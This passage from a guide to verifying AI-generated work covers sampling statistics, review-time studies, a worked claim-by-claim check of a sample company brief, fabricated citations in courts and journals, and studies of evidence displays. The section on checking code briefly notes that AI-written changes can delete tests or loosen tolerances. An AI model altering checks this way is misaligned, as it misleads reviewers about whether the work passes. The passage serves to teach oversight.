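Another way to check less is to use a tool that states how confident it is in each answer. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated companies, tested whether this lets reviewers skip some outputs while keeping errors within a set limit. When a tool gave no confidence rating, reviewers had no safe basis for skipping anything and had to check 100% of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence reduced this to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own answers reduced the share further, to 44%, but errors then exceeded the limit. Reviewers should therefore test a tool's confidence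 ratings against known answers before relying on them.

When many people will use the same output, having one qualified person check it before release takes less work than having every user check it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials in a university course, recommends this for large introductory classes. It also recommends logging how long each check took and what it changed, so that a decline in checking is noticed early.

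A team needs to set aside enough time for whatever level of checking it chooses. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming competitions, participants who preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when under time pressure.

### The rule of three

A reviewer who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold, and only checking can provide it. If the error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^k. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If all k drafts are correct, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty correct drafts show only that the error rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below about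 1%.

To show that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example takes 352 drafts, all thoroughly checked and all correct. With one wrong draft among them, the number needed rises to about 560. The calculation also assumes that the people who check the drafts miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of errors, they need about 440 drafts with no error found. (A later section explains how to estimate a catch rate.)

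The requirement is easier to meet when errors cost less or checking costs more. Another AI system in Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Checking was worth its cost in that experiment only from an error rate of 4.5%, so those briefs were not worth reviewing. However, the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, and drafts based on the same filings may succeed or fail together, so the true limit is somewhat higher than 2.1%. The result also applies only to that system and that kind of brief, so a different system or task would need a new count.

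Even a long run of correct drafts doesn't show that a particular high-stakes document is correct. An error rate below 0.85% still allows up to eight wrong drafts in every 1,000, and the sample doesn't show which ones. The error rate also has to be lower to justify skipping the check when more is at stake. If a missed error took up 1,000 hours instead of ten, it would take about 36,000 correct drafts to show that no check was needed. Few organisations have that many documents of one kind, and the AI system would probably change before anyone had checked them all.

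Sampling claims within the document has the same weakness. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of the 200 claims in the company brief at random. If one of the 200 is wrong, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it. If ten are wrong, it will still miss all ten about a third of the time.

### How long checking takes

The most detailed estimate of review time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare AI-written results with human ones. In the 220 tasks analysed for speed, the work took a professional 404 minutes on average, and assessing the AI's version took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster than the professional.

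Most of that advantage disappears once someone reviews the work. GPT-5's version beat the human one 39% of the time. If a professional reviews each AI version and redoes the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Repeated attempts by GPT-5 raise this to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, a single attempt followed by review and any redoing took longer than working without AI.

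These estimates are rough. Patwardhan and colleagues used grading time as a stand-in for review time, but comparing two results is a different job from looking for errors. Assuming that every losing version must be redone from scratch is also pessimistic, since graders often considered those versions usable. Newer systems need less rework, but Lijo calculates that even if every result were acceptable, a process with 109 minutes of review could be at most about 3.6 times as fast. Any further speedup requires reviewers to check faster or check less. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that for routine work that no program can check, such as standard reports, human review time grows in proportion to the amount of work.

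Part of the difficulty is knowing when to stop. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains that writers usually know when their work is finished, but reviewers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If they find one, they correct it and check again, and if they find none, the effort can feel wasted. Feigh calls the time and mental effort this takes the "verification burden", with a link to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Reviewers can in principle use Koopman's theory to decide when to stop, but only if they have some idea of the error rate and the costs.

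Checking can also make a task more tiring. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found in an experiment that AI help increased the mental workload of understanding computer code for people at every level of experience. The researchers attribute this to participants having to compare the AI's explanation with the code as well as understand the code itself. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners, who reported saving time but also spending new effort on reviewing and correcting. The survey could not establish whether their total workload had risen or fallen.

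Larger surveys give weekly totals, but AI companies commissioned them and the figures are estimates from memory. DIGIT reports that British employers surveyed for UnlikelyAI estimated their staff spent 2 hours 30 minutes a week checking or redoing AI output, compared with 2 hours 41 minutes using the tools. People Matters reports that workers surveyed by Glean said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable. Glean's total includes time spent giving the AI background information, so the two surveys measure different things.

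### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Feigh writes that checking often offsets the gains from AI, and that existing studies do not show a universal cost of verification. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, draws a stronger conclusion from her essay: that checking wipes out the gains and AI is more trouble than it is worth.

The trials that Lijo compares had mixed results. In one, people completed writing tasks in 40% less time with AI and received higher grades. In a trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use early-2025 AI tools. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that, despite the average slowdown, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. In a follow-up in late 2025, returning developers were 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR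 warned that the selection of participants and tasks may have affected the result.

Measuring time alone cannot settle the dispute, because skipping the check always looks fast. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, sends it off with both errors and finishes in six minutes.

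A fair comparison must therefore also count escaped errors. In an experiment with management consultants, the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so using AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

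In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI speeds up work when errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test, but that checking can outweigh the benefit when mistakes are serious and hard to see. The search model implies the same, since c is low when errors do little harm and κ is low when outputs are easy to test. For the company brief, c is high and κ depends largely on how quickly the reviewer can find the line of the filing that each figure comes from.

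## Checking a document claim by claim

Suppose an AI system wrote this paragraph for the company brief:

> The company had revenue of $840 million in 2023, of which $546 million came from its main region. Its largest customer accounted for 15% of sales in that region. A court has dismissed a former distributor's lawsuit against the company. The company's bank loan is not due until 2027, so it will not need to raise cash before then.

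The paragraph reads well, but it misreports one source, sets one number against the wrong total and leaves out an exception. A reviewer can find all three errors by working in this order:

1. *Split the text into claims.* The paragraph has four sentences but six claims, because the first and last sentences contain two each.
2. *Mark the claims that carry the conclusion.* The client will act on the claim that the company won't need cash, which depends on the claims about the lawsuit and the loan. The reviewer checks these first, in case time runs out.
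3. *Find each source independently.* The reviewer gets the annual report and the loan agreement from the SEC's website, without relying on any link, quotation or summary in the brief.
4. *Ask four questions about each source.* Does it exist? Does it support the claim as written? Does the surrounding text change its meaning? Is it still current?
5. *Recompute the numbers and check the units.*
6. *Test the inferences.* At each "so" or "therefore", the reviewer assumes that the facts before it are true and looks for a way the conclusion could still be false.
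7. *Read from the source back to the output.* The reviewer goes through the filing and asks what the brief should have mentioned.

| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue was $840 million | The same figure in the income statement | Correct | |
| 2. The main region brought in $546 million | The same figure in the table of regional revenue | Correct | |
| 3. The largest customer accounted for 15% of the region's sales | The customer bought $126 million of goods, all in the region. This is 15% of total revenue but 23% of the region's | Wrong denominator | 5 |
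| 4. A court dismissed the lawsuit | The court dismissed one of the distributor's three claims, and the other two go to trial in 2024 | Misreported source | 4 |
| 5. The loan is not due until 2027 | The date is right, but the bank can demand its money at once if the loan exceeds three times operating profit | Omitted exception | 7 |
| 6. The company won't need cash before 2027 | Losing the trial or breaching the loan condition could require cash much sooner | Does not follow | 6 |

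A read-through would miss the errors in claims 3, 4 and 5 because nothing in the paragraph contradicts those claims. A quick lookup could still miss two of the errors. The filing gives the customer's share as 15% of revenue, so a reviewer who searches for "15%" will find it but may not notice that the brief applies it to a smaller total. The annual report's note on debts gives the loan's date as 2027, and a reviewer who stops there will pass claim 5. The exception is in the loan agreement, which the company filed as a separate exhibit. It matters because the $120 million loan was 2.9 times operating profit of $42 million, and the bank could ask for its money back if profit fell below $40 million.

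Claim 6 is the only one a careful reader could question without opening a source, because companies need cash for many reasons besides repaying a loan. Courts now see whole documents with this weakness. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings that cite real cases but show no sign that a lawyer engaged with the facts or the research. A reviewer who only looked up the citations in such a filing would find no errors.

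The second step is close to what experienced reviewers already do. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who review papers for leading computer science conferences. These reviewers checked citations selectively and sensibly started with those that a paper's main argument depended on. But some skipped background citations when the surrounding text seemed reasonable or matched what they already believed. That shortcut is less reliable for AI-generated work, because fluent AI output nearly always seems reasonable.

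### Sources that do not exist

Court filings are the best public evidence of what happens when people skip these steps, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations and judges publish what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case, a brief cited seven court decisions that did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on October 12, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US cases and people representing themselves in 885. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the worldwide total had reached 2,334 by November 23.

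Nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text or how many errors went unnoticed, so the total can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. His count of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he attributes mostly to better AI models. That is plausible, since Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing for the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models invented almost no references. The fall may also be partly due to delay, because Charlotin adds decisions as he learns of them.

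A search result is not enough to confirm that a source exists. The citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented decisions in *Mata*, led to a different, real case, so someone who looked up only the volume and page would have found something there. The judge then attached the fake decision to his own as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, both initially added the fake decision's full text and linked the citations inside it. They removed the text within days, but until then a search could have returned it.

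A search engine may also put an AI-generated answer above its results. In November 2026 a senior British prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian as saying that the reference is understood to have come from such an answer. The reviewer therefore has to open the decision itself and check that the name, court, date and number all belong to the same document.

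Invented references also get into published research. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues reported the largest audit of biomedical papers in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. Their software scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, it checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. The researchers also used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.

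An analysis found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked. But the problem is growing quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

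The true number is probably higher, because an invented paper often has no PubMed identifier and the audit left out references without one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in biomedical papers and in preprints from several fields, and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Some invented references come from deliberate fraud rather than AI, as Topaz and colleagues acknowledge in the opening of their letter (reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*). They count a reference as fabricated only if no publication has the title it gives, so their count excludes real papers cited for findings they don't contain.

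A report by the consulting firm Deloitte Australia for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contained both kinds of error. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) lists three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment among the report's errors. The department told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract. A search for the academic works would have shown that they did not exist, but someone had to open the judgment to find that the quotation was false.

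The revised version of Deloitte's report dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. A note in it, quoted in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025), describes the changes as corrections to citations and the reference list. But an invented reference also leaves the claim it was attached to without support, so someone has to find a real source for that claim, reword it or delete it.

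### Real sources that the output misrepresents

AI-generated errors in court filings now often involve false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, as Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a US federal appeals court decision. Wholly invented cases may no longer be the typical error. The brief in *Fletcher* had 16 invented quotations, 15 attributed to real court decisions and one to the opposing side's brief. It also contained five other serious misstatements. One was that an earlier court had reversed a penalty in *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, when that court had upheld it.

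The lawyer said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and later blamed "paraphrased summaries" in online databases. The judges searched the databases she named and found no such summaries. They concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had checked none of it, and ordered her to pay $2,500. Even if her explanation had been true, she would have checked the brief against someone else's summaries of the decisions, not the decisions themselves.

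Charlotin separately records invented sources, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. Of 50 decisions from November 2025 in his database, 31 involved false quotations or misrepresented sources. In nine of these, he recorded no invented source, so a reviewer who only confirmed that each source existed would have passed every citation. The sample covers two weeks and includes only errors that a court noticed. Since a misdescribed case is harder to notice than a nonexistent one, the real share is probably larger.

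An existence check misses these errors because it doesn't test what the output claims about the source. A search for *Lewis v. Brown & Root* finds the same decision whether the brief says the court reversed the penalty or upheld it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that skimming can also miss the error when a real case is cited for the wrong point, because the case often comes from a related area of law.

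Quotations are the easiest part to check, because the reviewer can search the source for the exact words. In *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), a filing attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier decision called *Deutsch*. The judge found that *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant, and that the sentence did not appear in any case she could find. A paraphrase has no exact words to search for, but the reviewer can check it by reading the relevant part of the source, writing down in one sentence what the court decided, and only then looking again at the output's version.

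The same court later dealt with a brief that contained fabricated quotations, which Will (2026) described in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The day after the opposing side pointed them out, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The new version still cited the case *Perconti* for the idea that people who manage a company usually have a financial stake in it. *Perconti* doesn't contain that idea and is about spending company money for personal benefit.

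Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that this lawyer left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. His firm was large, with more than 200 employees trained in the ethics of AI. Large firms are unusual in such cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that 90% of the firms in 114 earlier US cases had at most 25 lawyers. Her figures do not show that small firms check less carefully, because nobody has counted how many firms of each size use AI.

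Reviewers still need to open the source when they use specialised tools. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which AI legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may do better, but several recent court decisions involve tools of this kind.

### Rules that make the signer responsible

Some courts have responded by changing what people promise when they sign a filing. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's rules in case No. SC2026-0673. Anyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule took effect on June 15, and the Supreme Court accepted comments on it until August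 11.

The Florida court also barred lower courts from setting their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. The duty is therefore the same whether or not anyone used AI, which makes sense because readers often can't tell. In a Missouri case in Charlotin's database, for example, the court eventually accepted evidence that a person, rather than an AI system, made the errors.

The word "exist" clearly covers invented cases. "Accurately cited" is less clear, and the court did not define it. It certainly covers a wrong page number, and it may cover citing a real case for the opposite of what it decided. The rule's separate "good grounds" requirement would probably cover that kind of misstatement, but it applies only to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. The new requirement has no such qualification.

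The appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a person had checked the text it produced. It rejected the idea because existing rules already required accuracy, and posted a reminder on its website. We don't know whether certification or a reminder makes people check more. The Delaware lawyer signed his brief under a rule that already required a reasonable inquiry.

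### Context and date

An output can mislead even when its source exists and contains the exact words it quotes. In 1980 a medical journal published a short letter stating that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Fang and colleagues describe how later writers cited it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. The letter has more than 1,700 citations on Google Scholar. In a 2017 analysis, fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that it concerned hospital patients and did not apply to people taking the drugs at home, where much opioid addiction occurs. A reviewer who searched the letter for the quoted words would have found them, but would also have had to check which patients the letter was about to catch the problem.

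People made this mistake long before generative AI, but an AI system that summarises the later papers may repeat it. The reviewer should therefore read enough of the earliest source for a claim to learn who or what the claim applies to. In a court decision, this includes checking whether a sentence states the court's own view or describes an argument that the court rejected. In an annual report, it includes reading the footnotes to a table.

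Outdated sources seem to cause fewer court cases. Only two of the 50 decisions from Charlotin's database involved outdated law. In one, a lawyer relied on a repealed law, and in the other, on an overturned decision. Both filings also cited invented cases, which may be why anyone looked at them closely.

### Checking code

For a program, the specification, which describes in writing what the program should do, takes the place of the filing. Each behaviour it requires is a claim to check. The reviewer should start by running the program on realistic inputs, somewhere it can't damage real data. Reading the code first is less useful, because code can look tidy and still give wrong answers.

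Next, the reviewer writes tests from the specification, preferably before looking at the code. Suppose the specification asks for revenue growth as a percentage of the previous year's revenue. Revenue rose from $800 million to $840 million, so the right answer is 5.0%, but the program divides the $40 million increase by the current year's revenue and returns 4.8%. If someone writes a test by running the program and copying its answer, the test will pass despite the error. A reviewer who works out 5.0% by hand and uses that in the test will see it fail.

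The tests should also include awkward inputs, such as a company with no revenue in the previous year, a missing year, or one figure in thousands and another in millions. If the specification doesn't cover one of these, the program's users need to decide how to handle it, and the reviewer should not simply accept what the program does.

The reviewer then reads the diff, a list of the lines that differ between the old and new versions of the program. It can reveal changes that nobody requested, such as a deleted test, a looser tolerance or a hidden error message. For each changed line, the reviewer asks which requirement it serves. If the new version uses an outside software package, the reviewer confirms that the package exists and is the intended one, since AI systems can invent package names just as they invent references.

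To find omissions, the reviewer goes through the specification line by line and looks for each requirement's code and test. A feature the AI system left out will not appear in the diff, and its absence will not make any existing test fail.

### Checking extracted tables

When an AI system copies figures from documents into a table, each cell is a claim, but much of its meaning comes from the row label, column heading, unit and notes. For example, "546" might be right only for the main region, in 2023, in millions of dollars. The reviewer finds the exact place in the source that the cell came from and compares the number, labels, unit and notes. This is faster if the AI system has recorded a page number for every cell, but the reviewer still has to open the page.

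Checking totals is useful but catches only some errors. Suppose the company's three regions had revenue of $546 million, $210 million and $84 million, which add up to $840 million. If the AI system swapped the second and third figures, the total would still be $840 million. Adding up a column can expose a misread digit or a missing row, but not figures in the wrong rows or a whole column taken from the wrong year.

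Some errors come from misreading the source's conventions. Accountants often put negative numbers in parentheses, so an AI system that drops the parentheses can turn a loss into a profit. A dash may mean zero in one table and "not reported" in another. If a heading covers several columns, the system may attach it only to the first.

Empty cells need tracing too, because a blank can mean that the source has no figure or that the AI system missed it. In the loan covenant audit described earlier, tracing only the filled cells would not have exposed the 16 missed thresholds. The reviewer should also work from the source, count its rows and columns, and confirm that the extracted table includes every figure it should.

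## What to show the reviewer

To check one figure in the company brief, a reviewer may have to search a filing of several hundred pages. Software can shorten the search by putting the relevant passage next to the figure or linking to the right page. It can also highlight text that may be wrong, show how confident the AI system is, or explain why the figure is right. Some of these displays give the reviewer evidence to judge, while others give a verdict. Reviewers can miss many more errors with one time-saving display than with another.

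### The full source, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian national science agency CSIRO, asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about conservation research. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The system's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

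One group of 54 had the full article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
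| Right decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Catch rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them. In every 100 answers, 30 are wrong, and the reader either flags or accepts each of those. Right decisions minus acceptances equals the wrong answers flagged minus the wrong answers accepted. For the explanation group, that difference is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7. The flagged and accepted wrong answers add up to 30, so the group flagged (30 − 5.7) / 2, or about 12 of them. The rates are approximate because the 30% was an average.

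People with explanations missed more than half of the errors, a significantly larger share than either other group missed, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. They were about as confident in their judgements as everyone else, and they trusted the AI system that had extracted the answers more than the others did. The difference in catch rate between people given passages and people given the full article was smaller, and the researchers do not report it as significant.

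If the same rates applied to a brief with 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, the results would be as follows.

| | Full source | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 153 minutes | 110 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Escaped errors | 2.6 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| False alarms | 17 | 30 | 4 |

Showing the reviewer explanations instead of passages would save 25 minutes but let four more errors through. Showing passages instead of the full source would save 43 minutes but lead to 13 more false alarms. The reviewer could deal with those by opening the full source for every flagged claim, which would take about 29 of the 43 minutes. These figures are rough, partly because Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgements, and partly because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

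The explanations in this experiment were one-sided. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Despite this instruction, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The 41% catch rate therefore applies to an AI that was told to defend answers but presented as a checker. A system that tried to find errors might do better (the next section covers such systems). The result is still a realistic warning for a reviewer who asks a chatbot why a figure is right.

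The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. The researchers also left out articles for which people had hardly opened the supporting material, so the rates describe people who looked at it, which some reviewers in ordinary work would not do.

### Answers that draw on several passages

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers, such as a location, with answers that listed or summarised several things. One article described how leaving food out for predators cut their raids on a rare bird's nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong version of the answer instead reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

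For simple answers, accuracy was similar with all three displays. For lists and summaries, people who saw explanations were significantly less accurate than people who saw the full article. People who saw passages were also less accurate, but that difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The passage group also accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything they needed and they rejected what they could not confirm. This was an exploratory analysis of only three articles, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

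It does fit the examples from the company brief. A reviewer can confirm the revenue from one line of the income statement, but no single passage would show that the conclusion that the company won't need cash before 2027 is wrong.

In this experiment, the software used both the AI's answer and the name of the detail to search for passages, which can make a wrong answer look right. For example, a search of a filing for "70%" and "main region" might return the 2022 column and appear to confirm the swapped figure. A search for regional revenue in 2023 would be safer because it doesn't depend on the answer under review.

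### Citations that few people open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links separately and together. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta that was wrong half the time. In the table, disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as a catch, and disagreeing with a right answer counts as a false alarm.

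| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 1.39 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 1.44 minutes |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people both agree with Theta when it was right and catch its errors, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in catching errors. Error-detection rates were all low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong.

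The sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were generally accurate.

Some participants used the links as a sign of quality without reading them. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources. That rule would be useless in a tool that attaches links to everything, and an invented or irrelevant citation would make a wrong claim seem more credible.

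A reviewer is probably more likely to read a passage shown beside the claim than one on another website. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents for each claim in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the sources were on other websites, people clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the placement of the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

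Contradictions are another useful clue. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Most people still accepted that answer, although a simple division would have exposed the error. Overall, people followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

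### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Many AI systems now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, before the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems, some with the AI's justification and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time without it and 80.9% with it, a difference of about four judgements. The justifications therefore probably made little difference for these students, who could check much of the mathematics themselves.

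Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to compare more models. More accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for spotting errors, especially when the answer was wrong. Neither rewriting the justifications in another style nor adding well-calibrated statements of confidence helped. Two methods that added information from outside the original justification did help. One compared the justification with the model's other attempts at the problem, and the other used an external fact-check.

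People who cannot check an answer themselves may depend more on what the display shows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. About 25 people saw each display.

| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
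| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

The researchers conclude that two-sided arguments were the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. The summary also slightly improved both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and the full reasoning cut false alarms without lowering the catch rate. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a seven-point difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance. The one-sided argument had the lowest catch rate, but people rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

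The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in some AI solutions and showed 50 people the solutions in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct solutions. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct solutions, yet slightly more people preferred that format overall (26% against 22%). The detection and false alarm rates each come from only about 25 judgements. The false alarm rates are consistent with two false alarms for the step-by-step format and five for the plan format.

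Highlighting can also make reasoning easier to follow. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that marks which facts in the question support each part of the answer. In a test with 63 students, the highlights made checking faster. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) summarises the risk that highlighting, which can help people recognise correct answers, can also make incorrect ones persuasive.

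Radiologists did benefit from explanations. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (2026), a report on research in *npj Digital Medicine*, step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnostic performance and helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI's advice. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The step-by-step reasoning may have helped because radiologists can compare each step with the image, whereas the people in the CSIRO experiment had only the explanation.

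### Highlighting doubtful text

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on a task much like the company brief. Accenture's business researchers wrote summaries of company profiles with the help of text from ChatGPT. One group saw possible errors in orange and a list of missing information in blue. A second group also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or other sources and was therefore probably correct. A third group saw no highlighting.

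People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than people with it. They found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the group that saw only errors and omissions highlighted and 48% for the group that also saw purple text. The purple text had no clear benefit, and the group that saw it took longer than the group without highlighting, by 43% on the first summary and 61% on the second. Highlighting only errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time.

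The case for highlighting may be weaker than it looks because the tool did not exist. The researchers produced the highlights with a mix of software and human work, and a real tool might mark the wrong passages. The omissions were also limited to information mentioned in the prompt, so the tool would not have found a lawsuit that appeared only in a filing.

The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, which could have shown whether people stop checking unmarked text, but the article gives no separate result for those errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain text, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has already been checked. The method is weakest when a model repeats the same false claim each time it answers, because the method then finds little uncertainty to mark.

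A simple calculation shows when highlighting would backfire. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors in plain text. With highlighting, the reviewer catches 95% of the marked errors but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks a share h of all errors, the overall catch rate is

0.95h + 0.30(1 − h)

The reviewer catches 79% of the errors if the tool marks three-quarters of them, but 62.5% if it marks half. With these invented numbers, the tool has to mark more than about 62% of the errors to help. A reviewer who kept checking unmarked text as carefully as before would gain from any useful highlight.

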